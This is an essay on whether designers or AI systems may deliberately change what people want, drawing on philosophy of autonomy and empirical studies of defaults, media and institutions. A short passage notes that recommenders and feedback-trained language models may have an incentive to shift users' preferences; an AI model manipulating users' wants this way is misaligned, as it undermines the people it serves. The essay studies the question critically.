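# Reshaping human preferences: whether a designer or an AI system may change what people want

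## What does it mean to treat preferences as something to be designed?

Preference shaping is the practice of changing what people want, rather than giving them what they already want. Parents, schools, churches, advertisers and governments have always done some of it, and philosophers, economists and psychologists have long argued over when it is acceptable. The question is now also a practical one, because software chooses much of what people read, watch and buy, and companies train that software on signs of what its users like. Engineers who build it have to decide whether to treat users' wants as fixed or as something the system may change.

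In one of Aesop's fables, a hungry fox cannot reach the grapes hanging above it and walks off declaring them sour. Suppose a designer has the job of leaving the fox satisfied. The designer can give the fox the grapes, or change the fox so that it would rather not eat them. If the designer is scored only on whether the fox's wants match its situation, both methods get full marks, because neither leaves the fox wanting grapes it doesn't have. If the grapes are hard to pick, changing the fox will look like the better method.

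Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fable of the fox and the grapes a standard problem in philosophy and gave the name "adaptive preference" to a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person believes is available. In the title chapter, Elster observes that a utilitarian, who judges arrangements by how much satisfaction they produce, would see no "welfare loss" in keeping the fox from grapes it already thinks sour. Yet the fox thinks they are sour only because it is convinced it can't have them, so its opinion is a poor reason for withholding them. Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition, finds two separate complaints in this argument. The first is that satisfaction can't guide the choice between policies if wants adapt fully to whatever happens, because every policy would then satisfy them. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

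Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want what the world provides, and Holton grants that this can be perfectly rational. They are acting on a desire about their own desires. The fox in Elster's sour grapes example has no such plan, and a blind process changes its wants without its knowledge. In the design problem, somebody else changes the wants on purpose. A score that counts satisfied wants doesn't record who made the change or what the fox thought about being changed.

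### Beliefs, choices and preferences

Strictly speaking, the fox in the fable still wants sweet grapes but comes to believe, falsely, that these ones are sour. Many disputes about preference shaping depend on distinctions like this one between preferences and beliefs, so the vocabulary needs some care.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. It is a subjective evaluation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006), so "she prefers tea" can be true whether or not tea is better. A desire needs only one object, with no alternative to compare it to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), someone who desires tea will typically make a cup, feel the lack of it until then, and find her thoughts drifting back to it. Values are lasting, abstract preferences, such as a settled ranking of security above achievement.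 *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats them as the most abstract of four layers, the others being momentary wants, practical goals, and commitments tied to a person's identity. These layers can conflict, as when a dieter wants cake but also wants to lose weight.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how they may change. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has the first kind. A person who would be glad to be argued out of a prejudice but would resent being hypnotised out of it has the second. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call the second kind "preference-change preferences". They name it separately because they think how a person comes to have a preference matters as well as what the preference is.

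Suppose Nora drinks tea at work every afternoon, partly for the taste and partly to stay awake. If a colleague tells her, correctly, that the office tea has no caffeine and she switches to coffee, her belief has changed. If instead the manager moves the kettle two floors down and leaves a coffee machine beside her desk, and she drinks coffee but grumbles about it, only her choice has changed. But if after a year of coffee she finds that tea tastes thin, and she still chooses coffee when the kettle is back and the tea has caffeine, her preference has changed. A rough test is to undo whatever started the change and see whether she goes back to tea.

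The test is rough because the news about caffeine also reversed her ranking of the two drinks. A model published by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1977 helps to show what stayed put. The value U of an option X is an average over all the ways the world might be if X is true:

U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Here w is one complete way things might turn out, P is how probable the person thinks w is given X, and u is how much the person values w. News about caffeine changes P. Moving the kettle changes which options are available and how much effort they take. The year of coffee changes u, and most of the moral argument is about interventions that change u.

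Some economists would reject the exercise because they treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. On their view, Nora has no inner ranking that her choices could express or conceal. Their opponents reply that choices are actions, whereas preferences are states of mind, and that people have preferences even about things they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

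### Three stances

Standard economics has mostly taken preferences as fixed. Markets and policies may serve them well or badly, but economists need not explain them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe the traditional view that a critic may fault people for pursuing their desires inefficiently, but "the desires themselves are data". They go further and suggest treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people.

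Stigler and Becker apply this account to someone who grows to love good music, which seems a hard case for it. The person has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. People produce appreciation for themselves from listening time and accumulated skill. Listening today adds to tomorrow's skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation. The effective price of appreciation therefore falls, and the person consumes more of it, even though U hasn't changed. Nora's year of coffee could be explained the same way, as her learning how to enjoy coffee. Heroin works in reverse, because each use reduces the user's accumulated ability to enjoy it. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences would still be worse off if somebody prevented the use.

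They defend the assumption as a source of useful explanations. It may be one, but that is not a moral reason to leave preferences alone. If tastes never change, the question of whether anyone may change them does not arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped studying preference change after the 1977 paper. The encyclopedia also gives reasons to doubt that changes in information, prices and income can explain every apparent change in preference.

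Behavioural engineers have treated preferences as something to be set, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner was the frankest about it. He wanted "a technology of behavior", a phrase quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, and based it on the finding that an act becomes more likely when a reward follows it. Skinner (1971) argues in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that opponents of tyranny rightly attacked control by punishment but wrongly concluded that all control is bad. In his view, wages control a worker as surely as a whip does. He concludes that people should redesign their social environment, since they cannot escape it any more than their physical one.

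Skinner quotes Rousseau's advice that a pupil should do only what he wants but should want only what the teacher wants him to, and objects that benevolence is no guarantee against the misuse of power. He also calls a system of slavery so well designed that it does not breed revolt "the real threat". His remedy is to count all the consequences of a form of control, including painful ones that come later. But a consequence is painful in the relevant sense only if people tend to turn away from it, and a skilled enough designer could ensure that they never do. It is hard to see what objection Skinner could still make to that designer, which is the same gap as in the fox's score.

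Much of the philosophy of autonomy starts instead from the idea that people's preferences are their own even though history shapes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) concedes at the outset that everything anyone does is a response to circumstances beyond that person's control. Outside causes alone therefore cannot make a preference any less a person's own, though a minority of philosophers think they do. Still, some influences undermine self-government. For example, a woman whose education deprived her of the ability to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". Philosophers agree that brainwashing also undermines self-government, but they disagree about why.

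That disagreement is a weakness, since a designer who asks where upbringing ends and programming begins will get several incompatible answers. The view is attractive because it lets the same preference have different standing in two people, depending on how they acquired it. A fox that trained itself out of wanting grapes and a fox that a grape merchant trained out of wanting them may want the same things, and only this view treats the training as relevant in its own right.

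### From "preferences change" to "someone may change them"

Even if every design influences what people want, it does not follow that a designer may pick a preference and set about producing it. Defenders of deliberate preference shaping often begin with the factual claims that people's wants respond to their surroundings and that every design affects those surroundings somehow. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure interaction "are never neutral". These claims describe what happens, so defenders need a further premise to show that a designer is permitted to shape preferences deliberately.

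The case for designing preferences usually rests on the premise, often unstated, that if some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately is no worse than leaving it to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a good counterexample. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse what Jones did.

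The example shows that the premise is false as a general rule, but not that deliberate influence is always wrong. Jones harms his rival for his own gain, whereas a cafeteria manager who has to put something at eye level and picks the fruit neither harms anyone nor acts for personal gain. The two cases differ in purpose, effect and perhaps what the affected person would say about the influence. A better connecting premise would have to mention such things, for example that the new preference is better for the person or that the person has agreed to the process. Each of these conditions needs its own defence. Objectors also need to defend a connecting premise, because the fact that a preference is hers does not by itself entail that nobody may try to change it. If it did, teaching would be ruled out too.

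### Autonomy, paternalism, manipulation and nudges

Autonomy means governing one's own life by motives that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. A fence around the vineyard takes away some of the fox's freedom. A treatment that makes the fox dislike grapes removes none of its options but may still damage its autonomy. Most accounts of autonomy require some competence at reasoning and self-control, plus some condition that makes a motive the person's own, and they differ on that condition.

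Paternalism is interfering with or steering people, without their consent, for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin notes that acting without someone's consent differs from acting against their refusal, so the person may not know about the interference. He also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Forcing a driver who prefers safety to convenience to wear a seatbelt corrects the means, while forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind overrides the end. Preference shaping doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it leaves the motorcyclist free to ride without a helmet but tries to change whether they want to.

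Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. Common examples are guilt trips, nagging and playing on someone's fears. The definition is deliberately loose because few people would call all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion manipulative, and philosophers have not agreed on which kinds are.

A nudge steers people's choices by deliberately changing how options are presented, without removing any of them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea, and their standard examples include putting healthy food at eye level and enrolling employees in a pension plan that they can easily leave. In principle, a nudge helps people towards goals they already have, so it influences their choices without changing their preferences. Franklin and colleagues doubt that choices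 and preferences can be separated so cleanly in practice. They argue that people often come to like something after they start doing it, which undercuts the defence that nudgers influence only what people do.

### Systems that learn from clicks and ratings

One of the two kinds of AI system that matter most here is the recommender system, software that selects which videos, songs, products or posts to show a particular person. It predicts what that person will choose from their past behaviour, and often from the behaviour of people with similar records. Commercial platforms build these systems to get users to click, buy or stay longer. According to Franklin and colleagues, platforms have largely stopped relying on user ratings because they predict behaviour less well.

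A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. Usually, people then compare pairs of its answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate scoring model, which estimates how much a human rater would like any new answer. They then adjust the language model over many rounds to produce answers with higher scores. The score acts as a reward function, the number that training pushes a system to maximise, and stands in for what people want.

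Clicks and ratings are fairly weak evidence of preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues it from behaviour alone; the observer also needs assumptions about what the agent ought to do. The inference is harder still when a user's preferences change, and training may give a system an incentive to change them. If someone watches twice as many cookery videos in June as in January, the viewing figures can't show whether the recommender got better at matching their tastes or made them keener on cookery.

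## How far do institutions and circumstances shape what people want?

There is plenty of evidence that circumstances influence what people want, but how deeply depends on the kind of preference and on whether the person already had one. Researchers see only what people choose or what they tell a survey. Like a company whose users have taken up cookery videos, they have to work out whether a preference changed or only a belief, an option or a sense of what the neighbours expect. They can rarely undo the cause to check, as one might with Nora's tea, when the cause is a school system or forty years of communism.

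### Preferences put together on the spot

People often have no ranking of their options until someone asks for one, so they form it from whatever the question makes prominent. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran recount, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived it than when they read how many died, though both descriptions implied the same odds.

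In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested whether a preselected option affects how patients with an incurable illness choose between comfort and a longer life. The study included 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who had lung cancer or other incurable diseases of the chest. Each agreed to complete a real advance directive, a legal form for recording how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each patient one of three versions. One had an X already marking the goal of relieving pain and suffering, another had an X marking the goal of extending life, and the third had no X. Patients could cross out the marked option and initial a different one.

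The researchers analysed completed forms from 94 patients. Comfort was the choice of 77% of patients when it was the default, 61% when there was no default, and 43% when life extension was the default. An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Of the 95 who had returned forms, two decided to reconsider. One changed only the person who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never sent in a new form.

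Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about such care. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the form created such preferences. By the time of the call, each patient had signed the document in front of two witnesses or a notary, and would have had to do so again to change it. Some may have kept their answer out of inertia, while others may have come to believe in it. Giving the same patients a blank form a year later would better test whether the form changed what they wanted.

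*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) describes a larger trial of 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, of whom 264 returned valid forms. When comfort care was the default, 63.5% chose it, compared with 49.5% when there was no default and 37.5% when the default was life extension. The gap between the two defaults was 26 percentage points, down from 34 in the smaller trial. Over a median of 18 months, the groups did not differ in where patients died, how often they entered intensive care or what their hospital care cost.

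Defaults have much less effect on people who know what they want. Halpern and colleagues give the example of the American government's drug insurance for older people, which launched with a default annual deductible of $250. Most people chose a plan with no deductible.

End-of-life forms may also be an unusually favourable case for nudging. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias later that year, the average fell to 0.04, close to zero. Results varied so much between studies that some nudges probably do work, but the correction undermines the idea that a designer can expect a sizeable effect from rearranging options in general.

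### Bowles on markets and work

People spend decades in jobs and markets. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues that these institutions help produce the preferences that economists usually assume they only serve. Such preferences are called endogenous, and they are an awkward standard for judging the institutions that helped produce them. Bowles blames the neglect of endogenous preferences on a habit of thought that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown.

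According to the argument, economic institutions determine what people must do to make a living, and so whom they deal with, on what terms and for what reward. People learn from this which ways of behaving succeed, and carry what they have learned into the rest of their lives.

Without the last step, an institution has changed only behaviour. Bowles therefore counts a preference as changed only if the new preference also explains what people do outside the setting where they picked it up. This test is a useful alternative to undoing the cause, because a researcher can watch what Nora orders in a café without her employer having to bring back the kettle.

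Some of Bowles's best-known evidence does not pass this test. In one set of experiments, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had one player propose how to split $10 with another. Proposers offered significantly less when they had earned the role by doing well in a trivia quiz and the instructions described the split as an "exchange" than when chance had picked them and the instructions said "divide". Carpenter (2005) likewise found in *Endogenous Social Preferences* that people were less socially minded when they dealt anonymously or in competition. Bowles thinks market-like situations bring out selfish behaviour already in people's repertoire, rather than making people selfish, and he knew of no evidence that the effect outlasts the situation.

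It is harder to tell whether payment changes what people want. In a field experiment by William Upton, researchers offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people with a strong record of giving blood, those who got the offer were substantially less likely to donate. The money may have weakened their desire to help. Or they may still have preferred giving blood to keeping it, and keeping it to selling it, but the offer had turned a gift into a sale. In that case, the offer changed the option but not their preferences. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveys 50 experiments and finds that incentives commonly interact with people's social motives, sometimes displacing and sometimes reinforcing them.

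The evidence from work is better. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The pattern was statistically significant in eight of the nine groups he examined. Because the jobs themselves changed, it is hard to argue that passive people had picked passive jobs. The change also appeared outside work, as Bowles's criterion requires. Even so, the workers' behavior may have changed without a change in what they wanted, since someone worn out by a dull job may skip a union meeting that she still wants to attend.

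Melvin Kohn's surveys of male employees in Japan, the United States and Poland come closer to measuring values. Men who directed their own work put more value on self-direction in their children. Kohn and his colleagues used data collected over time to separate cause from effect. They found that independent men end up in jobs that give them independence, and that the jobs also affect how independent the men are.

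### Habit, choice and copying

Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, because people may do either without intending to. Repeated exposure alone can produce a liking. People also tend to bring their values into line with what they are already doing, which the psychologist Leon Festinger called dissonance reduction. His example is a factory worker who becomes a foreman. The worker suddenly has to give orders, which clashes with the opinions he held on the shop floor, and Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen fairly quickly.

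A single choice can have a similar effect. After people choose between two things, they often rate the one they picked higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. For example, someone who barely cares whether she holidays in Portugal or Greece may book Portugal, take the booking as a sign that she prefers it, and sincerely say so.

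People also copy each other. Bowles gives a simple model of how a trait, such as a taste or a moral habit, survives in a population. Suppose that a share p of people hold the trait and everyone else holds a rival one. People copy partly what is common and partly what pays. The shares stop changing when the two pressures balance:

ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = D(p)

A preference can be popular without serving its holders well, because people copy what is common as well as what has the higher payoff. Suppose a model gives these two influences equal weight, sets the strength of the pull towards the common preference at 1, and has that pull favour neither preference when each is held by half the population. A preference that 80% of people hold can then survive even though its rival's payoff is 0.3 units higher.

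In the model, institutions shape preferences by changing the payoffs, who meets whom, or whom people learn from. Compulsory schooling, for instance, gives every child in a country similar teachers to copy. Markets may reduce the benefit of being known as generous or trustworthy, because customers who never meet again have no use for a reputation.

Robert Edgerton's comparison of farming and herding peoples fits the idea that people copy the majority. Herders generally valued independence more than farmers, but farmers who lived in a mainly herding tribe valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. Because both groups farmed, their work can't explain the difference, though the people around them might.

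Bowles acknowledges that few of the effects he proposes have evidence that would convince a determined sceptic, and that nobody knows how long a trait lasts once people leave the environment that produced it. Economists have since looked for events that exposed some people to a new institution but not others who were otherwise similar.

### Female leaders, soap operas and communism

Since 1998, the Indian state of West Bengal has reserved a third of its village council chief posts for women at every election, choosing the councils effectively at random. In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) used this random selection to study how having had a female leader affects people. Among councils where the post was not reserved in the 2008 election, women became chief in 11% of those where it had never been reserved and 18.5% of those where it had been reserved for the previous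 ten years.

To find out why voters had evidently changed their behaviour, the researchers had villagers judge descriptions and recorded speeches of an imaginary leader that were identical except for the leader's sex. In villages that had never had a reserved post, men rated the male leader as more effective than the female one. That gap disappeared in villages with a current or past reservation.

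The researchers also tested how villagers felt about female leaders, using a rapid sorting test that measures how readily people associate male and female leaders with good and bad. Villagers strongly favoured leaders of their own sex, and having had a female chief made no difference. When the researchers asked outright, both men and women said they liked female leaders less than male ones. Having a female chief did not reduce that dislike, and may have increased it among men. In Jeffrey's terms, the quotas changed P, the probability that a woman would govern well, and left u unchanged. People who wanted more women in office would still welcome the result, even though villagers' tastes changed little.

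Television may have led Brazilians to want smaller families. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, without any government population-control policy. Over the same period, the Globo network extended its signal across the country area by area, bringing evening soap operas that much of the population watched. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of these programmes in *Soap Operas and Fertility* and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one.

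They then compared births in areas that received the signal earlier and later. According to the published figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points. This was 5% of the average, about the same effect as an extra 1.6 years of education. The signal accounted for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

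The soap operas themselves probably contributed to the fall in births. Births in an area did not start to fall until Globo arrived, and a rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect. Parents who could receive Globo were also more likely to name their children after its characters. La Ferrara and colleagues describe television as a way of shaping preferences, but the census data they used did not measure attitudes. Women may have come to want fewer children, or they may equally have wanted fewer all along and learned from the programmes that a small family was respectable or that a husband could be persuaded. The effects were largest among women aged 35 to 44, many of whom already had children and were deciding whether to stop, which would fit any of these explanations.

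Germany comes closest to a test of whether preferences persist after the institutions that shaped them are gone, because people who had lived under communism in the East were still there after the state collapsed in 1990. In *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans using surveys from after reunification. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, East Germans were more inclined to think that the state, rather than the private sector, should be most responsible for people's financial security. This preference was strongest among older East Germans, who had spent longer under communism. In the paper's 2005 draft, the difference between East and West remained after accounting for economic incentives, so it was not just that poorer people wanted more help. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the two populations'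 preferences would take one or two generations to converge.

That may have been optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that a clear gap remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed. People born after reunification showed signs of having inherited the difference from their parents.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed in many social and economic ways before the Second World War. The occupying powers also treated the two sides differently, and about a fifth of the Eastern population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up. Those who left were not a random sample, and if people who disliked state control were more likely to go, the East would have looked more favourable to it even if communism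 had changed nobody's mind.

Selective flight doesn't obviously explain why the gap was widest among people who had lived under communism longest, or why it has narrowed since. Communism therefore probably changed some people's preferences, though by less than the raw gap. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in beliefs rather than preferences. A person who lost her job in the 1990s might want the state to provide security because she has seen a market fail to provide it, and more evidence could change her mind.

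### What resists change

People are still born with some preferences. Bowles quotes a review of food tastes by the psychologist Clark McCauley and colleagues, according to which babies dislike pain, bitter tastes and many kinds of strong stimulation, and like sweetness and certain kinds of touch. According to the same passage, people acquire almost all of their adult likes and dislikes. Many adults learn to enjoy bitter coffee, as Nora did, but the few inborn preferences still set limits, and hardly anyone learns to enjoy toothache.

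Learned preferences can also be hard to change. Ethnic groups keep distinctive food tastes for long periods, even though parents pass on very little of their individual taste to their children. Bowles takes this as a sign that children learn from the wider group, which would make such tastes hard to change one person at a time. Kanwal and Tran cite research that finds the same few broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, in many cultures. People rank these values differently, and the rankings shift between generations, but no society seems to have lost the desire for security.

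On the older evidence, advertisers have had less influence than one might expect from their budgets. Bowles cites studies from the 1950s in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food or soap. Later work found that media campaigns were effective when people only lacked information, but that face-to-face contact worked better for changing habits such as smoking. These studies predate advertising that adapts to the individual, so they are a poor guide to what it can do. The Brazilian soap operas also show that mass media can influence people, although viewers watched them for years and for pleasure.

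Preferences that people have barely formed change most easily. A pre-marked box or an idle choice can set them, and something equally slight may change them again. Views about the role of the state, family size or independence at work change over years or generations, usually along with the company people keep and the way they earn a living. The East German state controlled the schools for four decades, and the difference it left in people's preferences is slowly shrinking. In West Bengal, ten years of female chiefs changed villagers' beliefs but did not noticeably change what they liked in a leader. Aversions such as the one to pain hardly change.

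A designer may have the most influence over decisions that people face rarely, including some of the most serious ones in their lives, because people have had little chance to learn what they prefer. Someone who has bought soap hundreds of times knows which kind she likes, but most people fill in an end-of-life form once and can't learn from the result.

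## Can a preference with outside causes still be a person's own?

If schools, jobs and neighbours produce much of what people want, an engineer who proposes to produce something else may claim that nobody loses anything by it. The argument goes like this:

1. Every preference has causes that the person did not choose.
2. What comes from causes that a person did not choose is not her own.
3. So no preference is anyone's own.
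4. So an engineer who replaces a person's preferences takes away nothing that was hers.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. A few philosophers think people have a special power to cause their own decisions without anything else causing them to, but most others find this power too obscure to accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Step 2 is much weaker, because something can be a person's own without her having chosen it, as her native language and her kidneys are. It remains unclear what makes a preference her own, because a person can have a desire that seems alien to her. A woman who feels driven to wash her hands forty times a day, for example, may truthfully say that she doesn't want to. To distinguish such desires from a person's own, some philosophers look at what she now thinks of the desire, others at how she came to have it, and others at her relations with other people.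 All of them reject step 2, because none of their tests requires her to have chosen the causes of the desire.

### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires, a kind of meta-preference. On his hierarchical account, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her. His best-known examples are drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him. He can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him, as Frankfurt puts it in a line quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College. A "wanton" also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him. An addict who is happy to be addicted can't resist the drug either, but he counts as governing himself because he doesn't object to what moves him.

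Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, describes desires as raw material that people find in themselves and then accept or disown. He imagines feeling a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. He could satisfy it by firing a pistol, but he denies that this gives him even a weak reason to fire, because he doesn't accept the desire. People usually accept a desire without effort or even noticing, and weary resignation is enough.

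Unlike Aristotle, who thought that people are responsible for their characters because they partly caused them, Frankfurt holds that a person makes a desire or other trait her own by identifying with it, whatever produced it. He therefore thinks that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Causes outside a person's control limit her power, since she can't design herself from scratch. But they may happen to produce someone whose desires all agree, and Frankfurt can't conceive of a greater freedom than that.

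This answers the sceptic, but it also lets the engineer make a desire count as the person's own simply by installing it together with contentment at having it. The self-trained fox and the grape merchant's fox would be equally autonomous, provided that neither minded having lost its taste for grapes. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr quote him as saying that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice does not affect how autonomous the choice is.

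Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes Gerald Dworkin's definition of autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Dworkin adds that this reflection must be independent, which rules out hypnosis, subliminal influence and manipulative persuasion. But he admitted he had no general account of what separates influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it.

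The basic idea also has a gap. If a craving is a person's own only because she wants it to move her, something must make that second desire her own too. A third desire could approve of it, but would itself need the approval of a fourth. In one attempt to stop the regress, Frankfurt said that a person can make a "decisive commitment" to a desire. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* quotes critics who replied that he was merely forbidding further questions. The 2005 version does better, because if accepting a desire only means having no conflict about it, there is no further act that needs authorising. But a thorough engineer of someone's preferences would aim to produce that same lack of conflict.

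Marilyn Friedman objects that the higher desire may be the one that isn't the person's own. She describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. The woman strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. The hierarchical account counts her wish to be obedient as her own, but not her reluctance to wash up. Friedman thinks the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on the reluctance and tries to get rid of the wish.

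Most people dislike washing dishes, so the example hardly proves that the wife's reluctance expresses who she really is. But it does show that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. Colburn thinks people distrust her wish for obedience because they suspect someone brainwashed her into it. If so, they are judging the wish by its origin, which Frankfurt considered irrelevant.

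### How the desire arose

On a historical account, whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. John Christman proposed an exact version in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes. In paraphrase, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She noticed how the desire was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had noticed.
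2. Her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

A desire can be a person's own even if they didn't choose what caused it. Suppose Nora learned to like coffee after her manager moved the kettle. Her taste for coffee is her own if she wouldn't have minded the change had she foreseen it, but not if she would have brought in her own kettle to stop him from changing her tastes.

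In Friedman's example, the question becomes whether the wife would have resisted her training in obedience if she had understood what it was. If the training left her unable to question it, her failure to resist does not show that her wishes are her own. Another woman who had thought through the same wishes might hold them autonomously. So a historical theorist can criticise the upbringing without claiming that nobody could autonomously want to obey. The theorist must still say which influences inhibit reflection, a problem Dworkin left unfinished. Colburn suggests looking for influences that work only while they stay hidden.

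Alfred Mele's best-known cases involve two people who end up with the same values. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to become wholehearted about it and succeeded. Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. As a teenager she had been petty and somewhat cruel, and had worked hard to change. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes surprised to find she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

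Sally now endorses her desires as fully as Chuck endorses his. Cyr notes in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* that Mele wrote the story so that Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions. Mele concludes that she is not responsible for the killing, and most participants in experiments with similar cases seem to agree. But responsibility is not quite the same as ownership. The philosopher John Martin Fischer has argued that people are detecting a loss of autonomy in such cases, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, Sally's case is better evidence about ownership than about blame.

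In Mele's reverse version of the story, the psychologists give Chuck values like Sally's, and he then does charitable deeds. Many people would give him no credit for them, so an engineer can't make implanted values a person's own by choosing good ones. Some philosophers resist the historical conclusion. Björnsson (2020), in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, argues that a theory with no conditions about history can explain why a sudden reversal of values reduces blame, and that the intuition that it removes blame entirely should be explained away.

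Sally's case also raises a problem for Christman's test. When she was kind, Sally would have fought the operation, but now that she is murderous, she might be grateful for it. Christman later changed his theory to ask whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after sustained reflection on how it arose. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, objects that her answer would depend on the mind she has now, which the manipulator may have created. But it would be wrong to let the earlier person's objection decide the matter. A bigot might have avoided a new colleague if he had known that their friendship would cure his prejudice, and it would be odd to say that his tolerance is therefore not his own.

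On Mele's proposal, as Weimer explains it, a value is not authentically a person's own if it reached her by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life and she is practically unable to get rid of it as a result. These include the capacities to assess her values, revise them, and identify with some of them after informed reflection. The colleague changed the bigot's mind through those capacities, whereas the psychologists bypassed Sally's. The proposal doesn't depend on asking either the bigot or Sally. According to Cyr, Mele's conditions for responsibility no longer refer to values that a person can't shed.

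A desire with a good history can still stop being a person's own. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction herself. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. Although it developed exactly as she intended, she no longer controls it. So for a desire to remain a person's own, she must keep some power to change it.

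### What other people contribute

Relational theorists point out that nobody could have autonomy without other people, even though Sally's case makes other people look like a threat to it. A child learns to weigh reasons, and to think her own opinion worth having, from people who listen to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how other people can also prevent someone from developing the self-respect and self-trust she needs to form her own point of view. If relational theorists are right, step 2 of the sceptic's argument is backwards, because a person needs causes she didn't choose in order to have preferences of her own.

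*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes causal and constitutive versions of the claim that autonomy is relational. On the causal version, relationships help people develop and keep using the capacity for autonomy, which is almost certainly true. On the constitutive version, a person's social position is part of what her autonomy consists in, so a slave with a thoroughly independent mind would lack autonomy simply because he was a slave.

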